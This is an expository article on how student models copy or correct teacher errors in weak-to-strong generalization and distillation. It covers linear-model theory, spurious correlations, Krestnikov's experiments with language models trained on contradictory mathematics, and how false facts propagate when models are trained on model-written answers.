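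Suppose for now that the true rule lies on the table. The teacher's error $e$ is the arrow from the true rule to the teacher's rule. It has a horizontal part $Pe$, which the student can represent, and a vertical part $Qe$, which it cannot. By Pythagoras's theorem,

$$\underbrace{\|e\|^2}_{\text{teacher's error}} = \underbrace{\|Pe\|^2}_{\text{copied}} + \underbrace{\|Qe\|^2}_{\text{filtered out}} .$$

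Projection removes the vertical part, so the student's squared error is $\|Pe\|^2$.

For example, a student has to predict how many minutes late a train will be. The true average depends only on whether the train runs at rush hour, which is also all the student knows about the train. Half of the trains run at rush hour, and it rains half the time, independently of rush hour. One teacher's estimates are 2 minutes too high at rush hour and 2 too low otherwise, with a further error of 1 minute added in rain and subtracted in dry weather. A second teacher's errors follow the same pattern, but with 1 minute for rush hour and 2 for rain. Both teachers are wrong by 3, 1, −1 and −3 minutes equally often, so both have a mean squared error of 5.

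| | Teacher's error | Copied | Filtered out | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Second teacher | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The teachers make the rain error every time it rains, but the student cannot predict when it will occur, so the error averages out like a random one. If the student also had the weather as an input, it would copy all of each teacher's errors. The linear students in OpenAI's experiment were like a student with that input, because they could use every feature that their teachers used.

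The same split explains why a student corrects the length teacher's errors if it can only add a score for wording to a score for length. Code complaints as +1 and other messages as −1, and suppose the wording reveals the true class perfectly. The teacher is off by 2 on a fifth of the messages, so its mean squared error is 0.8. The student gives the wording a weight of 0.6 instead of 1 and copies 0.16 of the 0.8, which is too little to change the sign of any answer. If the student also has a feature that multiplies wording by length, it copies the whole error.

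When the true rule lies off the table, even correct labels leave the student with an error $A$, the squared distance from the true rule to the table. With the teacher's labels, the student's error is $A + \|Pe\|^2$. Li and Cai give an example with $A = 2$ and the same two splits of a teacher error of 5. The student's error is 3 with one split and 6 with the other, so the student does worse than the teacher in the second case.

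### Adding random errors

So far the student has had unlimited data. Now suppose it has $n$ labels and $d$ features, and each label also contains an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$. If the features are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1, the student in effect estimates each weight by averaging over $n$ labels. The random errors therefore leave each weight with a variance of about $\sigma^2/n$, as in repeated weighing. The squared errors of the $d$ weights add up, so

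$$\text{student's squared error} \approx \|Pe\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} .$$

With ten features and random errors of typically 10 minutes ($\sigma^2 = 100$), the student of each teacher would have roughly these errors:

| Labels | No systematic error | First teacher | Second teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 4.01 | 1.01 |

When data are limited, the filtered part adds scatter, because the share of sampled trains that run in rain will not be exactly half. Here this raises the variance only from 100 to 101 or 104.

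The formula applies to errors that arise separately for each label. If a teacher model was trained on noisy data and now answers consistently, the noise has become part of its rule, and more labels from this teacher do not reduce the error that the student copies.

### Disagreement and gain

In the tabletop picture, the part of the teacher's error that the student filters out is also the distance between student and teacher. So if the true rule lies on the table, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by their mean squared disagreement. For the second train teacher, that disagreement is 4, and the student's error is 4 lower than the teacher's.

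Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved a more general version in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, for squared error. The student's possible rules need not form a flat surface, but they have to be *convex*, meaning that any blend of two rules the student could learn is also a rule it could learn. The true rule must be among them, and training must find the one closest to the teacher. Then

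$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{disagreement}.$$

Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended this in 2025 to other measures of error, including the one normally used to train classifiers, but they still needed convexity. Xu, Yao and colleagues point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2026) that deep classifiers typically violate this condition because of the step that converts scores into probabilities.

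Xu and colleagues assume neither convexity nor that the student can represent the truth. Their inequality holds on average over the randomness in training both models, and it has an extra term $\epsilon$ on the right. This term is zero if the student's answers equal the average of the answers from all the teachers that could have produced that student. For one example, a form of ridge regression, they prove that $\epsilon$ vanishes for a large enough student while the disagreement does not, so the student must improve on the teacher.

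Disagreeing with the teacher does not always make the student better. If the teacher is perfect and the student cannot represent the true rule, the two disagree by $A$ and the student is worse by exactly $A$. A larger gain also does not mean that the teacher is better. A gain of 4 on a teacher error of 5 leaves the student with an error of 1, while a gain of 1 on a teacher error of 1.5 leaves an error of only 0.5.

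### Choosing between teachers

A student copies only part of each teacher's error, so the most accurate teacher is not always the best one to learn from. Li and Cai prove that even knowing how strongly the teachers' errors correlate does not help. If there are enough features that the student can use and enough that it cannot, then with the same accuracies and correlations it could copy any share of the errors, from none to all.

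Choosing the most accurate blend of teachers can also produce a much less accurate student than another blend would. Suppose one teacher has an error of 9.01, of which the student would copy 0.01, and another has an error of 1, all of which the student would copy. If the errors are unrelated, the most accurate blend gives the second teacher 90% of the weight, and a student trained on it has an error of 0.81. Giving the first teacher 99% of the weight would reduce the student's error to 0.01.

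It is unknown how common such cases are in practice. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between teachers' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in all directions equally and 0.34 when the errors were more structured. Li and Cai have not tested real teachers.

Even unlimited unlabelled data cannot make up for a lack of correct answers. Li and Cai show this with two possible worlds that cannot be told apart without correct answers. Every item has three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the student can use only $u$ and $z$. In both worlds, the first teacher answers $2u+z+v$ and the second answers $-2u+z-v$. The true answer is $\frac12 u+v$ in world A and $-\frac12 u-v$ in world B.

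| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| First teacher's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Its student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Second teacher's error | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Its student's error | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The items, the teachers' answers and the students' answers are identical in the two worlds, but which teacher is better depends on the world, and so does whether a student improves on its teacher. The best blend gives the first teacher five eighths of the weight in world A and three eighths in world B. Each blend has an error of 2 in the world it is best for and 3 in the other. An equal blend has an error of 2.25 in both worlds, and no method can guarantee a lower error without correct labels.

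A single correct label is enough to tell world A from world B. When $u$ and $v$ are both +1, for instance, the true answer is 1.5 in world A and −1.5 in world B. In general, the number of correct labels needed to choose a blend depends on the number of teachers, not on how many features the student has. With $m$ teachers, $n$ correct labels and a mean squared label of at most $V$ for every item, the expected error of Li and Cai's method exceeds that of the best blend by at most $V(m-1)/n$. For ten teachers, $V=1$ and 900 labels, this bound is 0.01.

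With enough correct labels, it is better to train on them directly than to use the teachers. Suppose the student has 1,000 features and can represent the true rule, and the labels have random errors of variance 1. Training directly on $n$ correct labels gives an error of about $1{,}000/n$. Using them to choose a blend of ten teachers gives an error of about $9/n$ plus the error of the best blend. If the best blend has an error of 0.05, using the teachers is better with fewer than roughly 20,000 correct labels.

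The correct labels also have to cover the items on which the teachers err. If an error affects one item in a hundred, then 37% of the time, none of 100 randomly chosen correct labels will be for an affected item.

### Teachers misled by the background

In photographs, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. The background therefore has a *spurious correlation* with the animal, meaning that it usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. Pictures that break the pattern, such as a cow in a desert, form a minority group. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies how a student's gain depends on the size of this group in both the labelled data that trained the teacher and the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student.

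They analysed linear models in which the teacher's features mix the animal with its background and the student's features do so less. Their result is simplest when the two models encode the background in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of pseudo-labels. Let $a$ be the minority share in the teacher's data, $b$ the share in the student's data and $t$ the share in the test. Up to a common factor, the errors are

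$$\text{teacher: } p + D\,(t-a)^2, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + D\,(b-a)^2 .$$

Here $p$ measures how much the teacher's features mix animal and background, and $D$ how sharply the groups differ. With $p=2$, $D=20$ and a balanced test, the formulas give:

| Minority share, teacher's data | Minority share, student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
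| 10% | 50% | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 |

A student of a biased teacher does better on data with the same bias than on balanced data. The student cannot learn how the teacher uses the background, so it copies the teacher's average output for each animal across the backgrounds in its own data. That average is most accurate for the mix of backgrounds the teacher trained on, just as a fitted line is most reliable near the middle of its data.

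The common factor is $\sigma^2$ times the number of features describing the animal, divided by the number of the teacher's labelled examples. All the teacher's errors in this model therefore come from noise in a limited training set, and they would disappear with enough labelled data. The theory does not cover a teacher that learned a false rule from consistently wrong labels.

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction with five pre-trained image networks, training only the last layer. Three of their data sets linked objects to backgrounds (one with birds, one with cats and dogs, and one with other objects), and a fourth linked people's age to gender. The minority made up at most 5% of each original training set. Students gained more as the minority share in the unlabelled data rose, provided the teacher had trained on balanced data. When the teacher had trained on the original, biased data,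 students gained on all four data sets if the unlabelled data had the same bias, but they gained less as it became more balanced.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues trained the student a second time, using only the pictures on which it was most confident after the first round. They also replaced the usual loss with

$$\frac{1-q_{\text{label}}^{\,r}}{r},$$

where $q_{\text{label}}$ is the student's probability for the teacher's label. As $r$ approaches 0 this becomes the usual loss, $-\ln q_{\text{label}}$. A larger $r$ reduces the penalty for confidently rejecting a label. If the student gives the label a probability of 1%, the penalty is 4.6 with the usual loss and 1.4 at $r=0.7$.

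Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of model pair, data set and type of imbalance. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the data sets. For the worst-served group, the mean improvement was 21% on the bird pictures and 4% to 8% on the two other sets with a clear worst group.

When the teacher was biased and the unlabelled data were balanced, the confidence filter mattered more than the loss. The filter removed a disproportionate share of the minority pictures, which made the student's data more like the teacher's.

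### A student no larger than its teacher

The students that Liu and colleagues analysed had different features from their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that limiting the number of pseudo-labels is enough for a student to improve on its teacher, even when both have the same features and training method and there is no penalty on large weights.

If the student has at least as many pseudo-labels as features, only the teacher's weights fit them all, so the student becomes an exact copy. With fewer pseudo-labels, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the method picks the smallest. This is another projection, which keeps only part of the teacher's weights. On average it keeps more of the weights for features that vary a lot than for features that hardly vary, much as the second round of ridge regression does in self-distillation. The student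 improves on the teacher if the projection removes a larger share of the teacher's error than of the true rule. When all the features vary equally, both shrink in the same proportion, and the student cannot improve on the teacher.

The paper includes simulations with 400 features of very unequal variance and a teacher trained on 200 noisy labels. In one simulation, students with fewer than about 17 pseudo-labels did worse than their teacher because they had learned too little of the true rule. Students with more outperformed it, until the advantage disappeared at 400 pseudo-labels. More pseudo-labels can thus make a student worse, unlike more labels with fresh random errors. The paper cites work on language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which students' advantage similarly shrank eventually as the number of teacher-labelled examples grew.

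In a second model, however, the student must be larger than its teacher to gain. Each receives its own random combinations of the original inputs as features, and its size is the number of these features.

### When training changes the features

In all these calculations the student's features stay fixed, so the table doesn't change. Fine-tuning a whole network changes its features in ways that depend on the labels. The student may therefore learn features during training that let it correct an error or copy it. Also, a student trained on a blend of two teachers' labels is no longer the same blend of the students trained on each teacher's labels alone. Li and Cai's results depend on this fact.

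*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a student that does learn features. Its artificial items contain easy signals, hard signals or both, along with irrelevant noise. A hard signal can appear with either sign, so its effects on the teacher, a linear model, cancel, and the teacher can only guess when an item has no easy signal. When an item has both kinds, the teacher uses the easy signal to label it correctly. The student, a two-layer network, can learn the hard signal from these items and then recognise it in items where the teacher guessed.

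With plenty of data, the student provably reaches a point early in training where it gives the true answer for every training item, including those the teacher mislabelled. The evidence for what happens later comes only from simulations. In these, the teacher was right on 85% of new items. A student with 20,000 pseudo-labels was almost perfect at first, but fell back to about the teacher's level as it fitted the remaining wrong labels. A student with 2,000 pseudo-labels fitted all of them and still outperformed the teacher, while one with 75 did no better than the teacher.

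Oh and colleagues also tried a more natural task, judging whether pairs of handwritten digits were odd or even, with the digits from 4 to 9 dimmed to 2% of their brightness. The student was 1.4 points less accurate than its teacher with 500 pseudo-labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. This matches the predicted rise and fall, but the students' accuracy typically varied by one to four points between the five runs at each size, so the decline at the end could be due to chance.

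## Language models trained on contradictory mathematics

The linear students and two-layer networks above had one label per item. Language models often train on texts that answer the same question differently, so they must divide their probability among the answers. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied this with small language models trained from scratch, which, unlike OpenAI's students, had no earlier knowledge to counteract a wrong answer. In the current version of the preprint, Krestnikov withdraws several claims made in the first, mostly because the original measure exaggerated the models' preference for the truth.

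### One problem, two solutions

In the main experiment, a program generates 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the wrong solutions contain random errors, and in the other they follow one false rule for each type of problem.

For example, $3(2x+5)-4x$ expands to $6x+15-4x$, which simplifies to $2x+15$. A random error might change the last line to $2x+11$. The false rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so that $a(b+c)=ab+c$. It gives $2x+5$ here and causes the same mistake in every problem of this type.

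The models are transformers, the network design behind current language models, with 3.5 to 86 million parameters. They learn to predict the next character of text. The right and wrong solutions to a problem occur equally often and in the same format, so neither frequency nor style shows which is right.

### Why one false answer is not enough

The first version of the preprint compared the correct solution with a single false one and counted how often the model gave the correct solution the higher probability. This *pair accuracy* works when the corpus has only one false solution per problem, but random errors could have produced several. Suppose half the solutions to a problem in the corpus are correct and the other half are split equally among five wrong ones. A model that merely copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 10%. Pair accuracy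 is then 100%, although the model does not favor the correct solution beyond its frequency in the corpus.

The current version therefore adds up all the wrong solutions that the program could have written for a problem. If $c$ is the model's probability for the correct solution and $f_1,\dots,f_m$ are its probabilities for the wrong ones, the correct share is

$$\frac{c}{c+f_1+\dots+f_m}.$$

A model that copies the training frequencies now scores $50/(50+5\times10)$, or 50%, however many wrong solutions there are. A model that has memorised both solutions to every problem also scores 50%.

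The change of measure overturned one of the most striking results of the first version, that two competing false rules were enough to restore a preference for the truth. For each problem, the program chose one of several false rules at random. These are the results for the smallest model:

| False rules per type of problem | Pair accuracy | Correct share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
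| 3 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

Pair accuracy rose because the false rules' half of the probability was split between them. The correct share did not rise, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

Pair accuracy still matters for correction, because a student that always gives its most probable answer is correct whenever the true answer is more probable than each false answer separately, as with the scrambled digit labels. Such a student can answer correctly without preferring the truth.

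### Random errors and a coherent rule

The model with 86 million parameters had a correct share of 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with the coherent rule. The coherent false solutions are on average about half a character shorter than the correct ones, which makes them slightly more probable, because every extra character lowers the probability of a text. When Krestnikov used only problems whose correct and false solutions had the same length, the share was 49.3%, close to the 50% expected from copying.

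This measure therefore shows a real but modest preference for the truth over random errors, at 9 points above chance. Pair accuracy for the same models was 87.4%, which is 37 points above chance.

The two corpora also differ in how many steps of a solution are wrong, one for a random error and about three for the coherent rule. In a control with the smallest model, random errors that changed as many steps as the coherent rule gave a pair accuracy of 74.5%, compared with 47.2% for the coherent rule. The number of wrong steps therefore doesn't explain the contrast in pair accuracy, but this control doesn't show whether the correct share would also differ.

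Krestnikov also had the models write their own solutions to 500 problems, always choosing the most probable next character. The model trained with random errors got 52.8% right, and the one trained with the coherent rule got 35.6%. The gap was largest for factoring (70.4% versus 38.3%). The model trained with random errors got none of the multi-step arithmetic right. Splitting probably also explains part of the gap between the models. If the correct solution has half of the probability, it is still the most probable answer when several wrong ones share the other half, but it ties with the one wrong answer that a single false rule produces.

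### Smaller models and new problems

In a second kind of corpus, each problem appears only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. The results for random errors agree at 86 million parameters but not below:

| Parameters | Random errors, both solutions shown | Random errors, one solution shown | Coherent rule, one solution shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
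| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

The smallest model's share of 18.6% could reflect a lack of skill rather than a bias toward wrong answers, because a model that has not learned the mathematics also spreads its probability over wrong solutions. To measure this effect, Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus without any wrong solutions. The correct share should have been 100%, but it was 64.1% for the smallest model and 99.7% for the largest. Lack of skill can therefore lower a small model's share far below 50%, but it doesn't explain why the same small models did so much better when each problem appeared only once. When the models wrote their own solutions, random errors did less harm than the coherent rule at every size. The smallest model got 30.5% right after training with random errors and 20.8%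 after training with the coherent rule.

The 59.0% comes from problems the model had trained on. To test models on new problems, Krestnikov trained larger ones on samples from 500,000 texts, for so few steps that each model processed a typical text at most once. The results below are correct shares on problems whose solutions have equal lengths. Each model uses the transformer design of GPT-2 or Qwen3 but does not have the published model's training.

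| Model | Random errors | Coherent rule | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 86 million | 45.5% | 52.4% | 91.0% |
| GPT-2 design, 202 million | 48.5% | 51.9% | 92.2% |
| GPT-2 design, 413 million | 51.2% | 50.5% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3 design, 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 design, 474 million | 54.9% | 49.9% | 97.2% |

Only the two Qwen3 models clearly preferred the truth over random errors on new problems. The GPT-2 model of nearly the same size did not, with one run at 52.3% and the other at 50.1%. The result also depends on the choice of problems, since the share for the largest model in the table was 49.6% without the restriction to equal lengths. With the coherent rule, the share was about 50% for every model.

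### When the model can learn which false answer to expect

With random errors, the model cannot predict which wrong answer will appear. To test whether this unpredictability matters, Krestnikov made the choice of wrong answer learnable. In multiplication problems, the false answer was the true product plus one of ten numbers in a fixed table, and a digit computed from the problem determined which number was added. A model that learned this rule could predict the false answer exactly.

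The correct share was below 50% at every size tested from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Yet the correct answer was still more probable than the false answer selected by the rule. Of the probability assigned to these two answers, the correct one had 66.3% at 418 million parameters and 63.8% at 3.08 billion.

Both results are possible at once because the models had only partly learned the rule. For example, if a model assigns 47% probability to the true answer, 25% to the selected false answer and 28% to the other nine false answers combined, the true answer has less than half of the total but 65% of the probability assigned to the first two. A model that copied frequencies and had fully learned the rule would split the probability equally between those two. If it had not learned the rule at all, it would assign 50% to the true answer and 5% to each of the ten false answers, so the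 true answer would have 91% of the pair's combined probability.

Harder rules gave results closer to the second case. For the 474-million-parameter model, the figure rose from 65.1% to 88.6% when the choice depended on two digits and to 91.6% when it depended on three. The correct share returned to about 50%.

The learnable pattern evidently shifted probability towards false answers, but the student did not fully copy the false rule. The corpora with learnable and random choices contained different problems, so part of the shift may have come from the models learning multiplication less well from one corpus than from the other. Krestnikov therefore does not claim that these models prefer the false answer.

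In another condition, a hash of the problem determined the false answer, so the model could not compute the false answer for a new problem. At 474 million parameters, the correct share was 49.1%, compared with 49.6% for random errors. The two conditions also stayed within about a percentage point of each other in models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters. The models therefore treated fixed but unpredictable errors like random ones, although a share this close to 50% shows no preference for the truth in either condition.

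A model can fail to correct false rules even when they contradict each other. In one corpus, the false rules always made sums one too high and differences two too low, so they were inconsistent. The smallest model's pair accuracy was 49.0%, about the same as with a consistent false system. Presumably each rule was easy to predict from the type of problem.

Coherent errors lead to a tie, with one exception. Krestnikov built four corpora in which the false system took more and more information to describe. The simplest had a single false rule, but the correct share was above 50% at every model size: 62.6%, 63.0%, 57.5% and 55.6%, from smallest to largest. This false rule may have been harder to learn than the true one, since the correct share was closer to 50% in the larger models.

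### When the false rule is more common

When two rules are equally easy to learn, the model's preference depends on how often each appears in the training data. Krestnikov varied these frequencies for the smallest model, using corpora that showed one solution per problem. When the coherent false rule produced 60% of the solutions, the model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72.2% of comparisons. This rose to 85.3% at a frequency of 70% and 90.4% at 80%. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false solution.

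Random errors did not take over in the same way. In these corpora, the 86-million-parameter model saw one correct solution and one, two or four randomly wrong ones for each problem:

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share expected from copying | Correct share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The first figure is lower than 59.0% because this test included more problems. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, the correct solution had 36.1%, and the rest was split among an average of about eight possible wrong solutions. The correct solution was therefore still likely to be the most probable.

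A model's correct share can be above the copying level even if the model gives the truth no more probability than its frequency in training. Suppose it gives the truth 50%, the listed wrong solutions 35%, and wrong solutions that the program could never have written 15%. The measure ignores the last group, so the correct share is $50/85$, or 59%. The models trained without errors can't rule this out, because they show only how much probability such models give to the listed wrong solutions.

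This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. To produce the 56.3% in the first row of the table, about 22% of the probability for wrong answers would have to go to unlisted ones. The same fraction would give a correct share of only 24% in the last row, far below the measured 36.1%. But the fraction might rise as the errors become more varied.

### Consistently false names

Mathematics has exact rules, so Krestnikov also tried ordinary text. A program replaced the names, dates and numbers in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs in one of two ways. Random substitution drew a new replacement of the same type each time, so a paragraph on French history might mention the Japanese city of Kumamoto. Consistent substitution used the same list of replacements throughout, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". Half of the training paragraphs were altered.

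When false names consistently replaced true ones, the models preferred the true version of a new paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons, depending on model size. They learned the false names about as readily as the true ones.

With random substitution, the model preferred the true paragraph about 70% of the time. The first version of the paper presented this as evidence that the preference for truth extends to natural text, but the current version offers no interpretation. A paragraph has so many possible random replacements that each one is extremely rare, so a model that merely copied frequencies would prefer the true paragraph almost every time, which is more often than the measured 70%.

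Krestnikov then tried to calculate the correct share for paragraphs with only one replaceable name, which had 2,764 possible replacements on average. The measure failed because the tiny probabilities of thousands of false names added up to far more than the probability of the true one. Models trained on unaltered Wikipedia text should have scored close to 100%, but they scored between 1.7% and 5.6%. The Wikipedia experiment therefore supports the claim about consistent errors but provides little evidence about random ones.

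The same problem affects a test with educational web pages, in which contradictory mathematics made up 8% of the text. An earlier version reported a pair accuracy of 76.8% for random errors and 46.7% for the coherent rule. In the current version, the web-text results are presented as descriptive because the wrong solutions there could not all be listed.

### The compression hypothesis

Krestnikov based these experiments on an idea about data compression. Training a language model is equivalent to minimising the number of bits needed to store the training text, if more probable text gets a shorter code. A true rule is short and accounts for thousands of correct solutions. No short rule accounts for random errors, so each has to be stored separately. On this view, a model favours whichever set of answers it can describe more briefly, and a coherent false rule can be as short as the true one.

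Random choice between several false rules should then favor correct answers, because the model also has to store which rule applies to each problem. For 5,000 problems, storing the choices takes 5,000 bits with two rules and $5{,}000\times\log_2 10$, or about 16,600 bits, with ten. The share of correct answers should therefore have risen with the number of rules, but it fell.

That result comes from the smallest model, which may have been too weak to show an effect. However, the four corpora with increasingly long and complex false systems also showed no increase in the advantage of the truth. At 86 million parameters, the shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%.

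An early attempt to measure compression directly also proved unreliable. Across nine conditions, the difference in how well the program gzip compressed correct and wrong solutions had a correlation of 0.67 with pair accuracy. But having more kinds of wrong answer both raises pair accuracy and makes the text harder to compress. When the correct share was used instead of pair accuracy, the correlation was −0.90 across the five corpora with one to ten false rules, though with only five points this could be chance.

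The current version therefore presents compression as the motivation for the experiments and one possible interpretation of them. It treats the hypothesis as a description of an ideal learner, not a theorem about how networks train. The prediction of a tie between equally simple rules mostly held, but the more specific prediction that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the errors failed.

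An explanation based on predictability fits the results better. Adding rules leaves the false answer unpredictable, so it need not change the total probability that the model assigns to false answers. Making the choice learnable lowered the share of correct answers, as this explanation would suggest, but the experiment is inconclusive because of the possible difference in skill.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) offers a separate theory of why networks prefer simple features, also based on description length. It describes this preference as useful on data like the training set but harmful on other data, because a simple feature may be a misleading shortcut. So even if compression explains what networks learn, it would not always lead them to the truth.

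An earlier version of Krestnikov's preprint also tested whether contradictory evidence would help. For example, the false rule $a\times b=a(b-1)$ predicted 40 objects where a count found 50. These counts did not restore a clear preference for correct mathematics. Krestnikov's explanation is that the rule always falls short in the same way, so the model can learn the mismatch as a pattern. Adding a different excuse for every mismatch did not help either, and pair accuracy on problems without counts was 48.2%. Building checks from other areas of mathematics into the problems raised pair accuracy to between 60.5% and 70.9%, but Krestnikov did not measure the correct share in that test.

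### Independent evidence

Krestnikov, the sole author, has published the code and many of the individual results from more than 500 training runs, which makes the work easier to check. But many conditions have only two to four runs, and the models with more than a billion parameters trained only on artificial mathematics. Other researchers have tested parts of the claim, mainly the part about random errors.

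*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) put random errors into the intermediate steps of addition problems while keeping the final answers correct. The errors slowed learning, but the model reached full accuracy with enough data. Liu and Lu instead replaced final answers with uniformly random numbers, so their experiment has no false rule for a network to learn.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* comes closer, because it compares random errors with a model's own mistakes. The researchers repeatedly trained models, most with only 14 million parameters, on the models' own answers to harder and harder problems. In multiplication and maze solving, errors accumulated until training failed, unless the researchers filtered the answers by length or majority vote. Those errors had patterns but did not come from a single false rule.

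*Formality is Favored* (2024) studied contradictory facts using biographies that gave conflicting details about invented people and differed in features such as style and spelling. According to Krestnikov, formality and surface quality predicted which version the models favoured. Models may therefore favour one of two equally common contradictory claims if it is better written. Krestnikov deliberately excluded this difference from the mathematical corpora.

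None of these four works trains a model on a true rule and a single false one at equal frequency. The nearest independent parallel is OpenAI's experiment with wrong labels on the longest prompts. The student models quickly learned this simple pattern of errors, but they had already been trained on ordinary text.

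## False facts that a teacher repeats

Krestnikov's models could learn a rule, true or false, from thousands of problems that followed it. No rule connects one person's birthday with another's, so a student that trains on a wrong birthday has much less evidence to correct it with.

Suppose a developer uses a language model to write factual answers for a student, and asks it for two birthdays 100 times each at a temperature of 1. For a composer, the teacher gives the right date 12 times and 44 wrong dates twice each. For an architect, it gives the same wrong date 95 times, the right date three times and two other dates once each. What the student learns depends on which answers the developer keeps:

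| Training data | Composer's birthday | Architect's birthday |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 answers, student answers at temperature 1 | right 12% of the time | right 3% of the time |
| All 100 answers, student gives its most probable answer | right | wrong |
| Only the commonest answer | right | wrong |
| One answer drawn at random | 12% chance of being right | 3% chance of being right |

The composer's true birthday is the most common answer because the teacher's wrong answers are split among different dates, just as chess players make different blunders. But this helps the student only if the developer keeps enough answers to show the split. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, write that developers typically train the student on a single sampled answer per question. A student trained that way will probably get the composer's birthday wrong. It will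 also be as confident of that date as of any other date it learned, because a single answer doesn't show that the teacher was guessing.

Cui and Pei show that, for a linear student, averaging several answers removes only the teacher's random variation, much as repeated weighing removes only a scale's random error. More samples would therefore help with the composer but not with the architect.

Students won't always correct scattered errors either. If the teacher had learned nothing about the composer and picked at random from 365 dates, the most common of its 100 answers would typically occur only two or three times and would almost certainly be wrong. A student trained only on that answer would learn to state it as fact, while training on all 100 answers would at least leave the student's probability spread over many dates.

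### Facts without a pattern

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) model arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, mathematically. In their model, the right answer to each question is drawn independently and uniformly from the possible answers, so knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help predict the next one. When they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

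Their theorem relates such errors to the share $s$ of training examples whose fact appears only once. This share estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that the training text never mentioned, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If $N$ is the number of training examples and every question has at least $m$ possible wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta .$$

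Here $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from actual frequencies. For birthdays, $m$ is 364. If 20% of the examples are facts that appear once and $\delta$ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with a hundred million. The theorem assumes the training text contains no errors, so these mistakes come from missing information. A model can avoid them by answering "I don't know", but then its probabilities no longer match the training text.

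In the earlier cases, students usually corrected errors they could not predict because they could predict the truth. For example, they could learn what a 7 looks like from thousands of other pictures. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays are an exception, because the student cannot predict the truth either. If its only source gives a randomly wrong date, the student can only memorise that date or learn nothing. Few real facts are this isolated, since a composer who published in 1850, for instance, was not born in 1900. But such clues usually rule out only some answers.

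Soft labels can carry information about facts missing from the student's training data. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained a small network to memorise points on a plane, each randomly assigned to one of three classes. They then trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the rest. Students trained on the teacher's soft labels got about 50% of the remaining points right, compared with about 30%, roughly chance, for students that saw only the class names. Soft labels give the student information about the shape of the function the teacher computes, which includes everything the teacher has memorised.

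In another experiment by Behrens and Zdeborová, on the addition task that Liu and Lu also used, some students reproduced every answer that the teacher had memorised but the students had never seen. This kind of leakage transfers whatever the teacher has stored. The labels were random, so a student could presumably pick up false facts in the same way.

### Where a correction could come from

If other facts don't help, a correction has to come from other texts about the same fact or from what the student has already learned. Suppose the student trains on both a document with the right birthday and the teacher's soft label. Its target is then the weighted average of the two, as in self-distillation.

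| Weight on the teacher | Composer: right date | Composer: each wrong date | Architect: right date | Architect: repeated wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 1% | 51.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.9 | 20.8% | 1.8% | 12.7% | 85.5% |

The document determines the composer's birthday at either weight. For the architect, the correct date is the most likely answer only when the weight on the teacher is below about 0.52.

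If a developer instead adds the teacher's answers to the training text, the number of copies matters. If the student learns only how often each answer appears, it will learn the architect's false birthday from the 95 copies unless at least 93 documents contain the right date. If the developer adds only the most common answer, two documents with the right date are enough to correct it. In practice, the order and style of the texts probably matter too.

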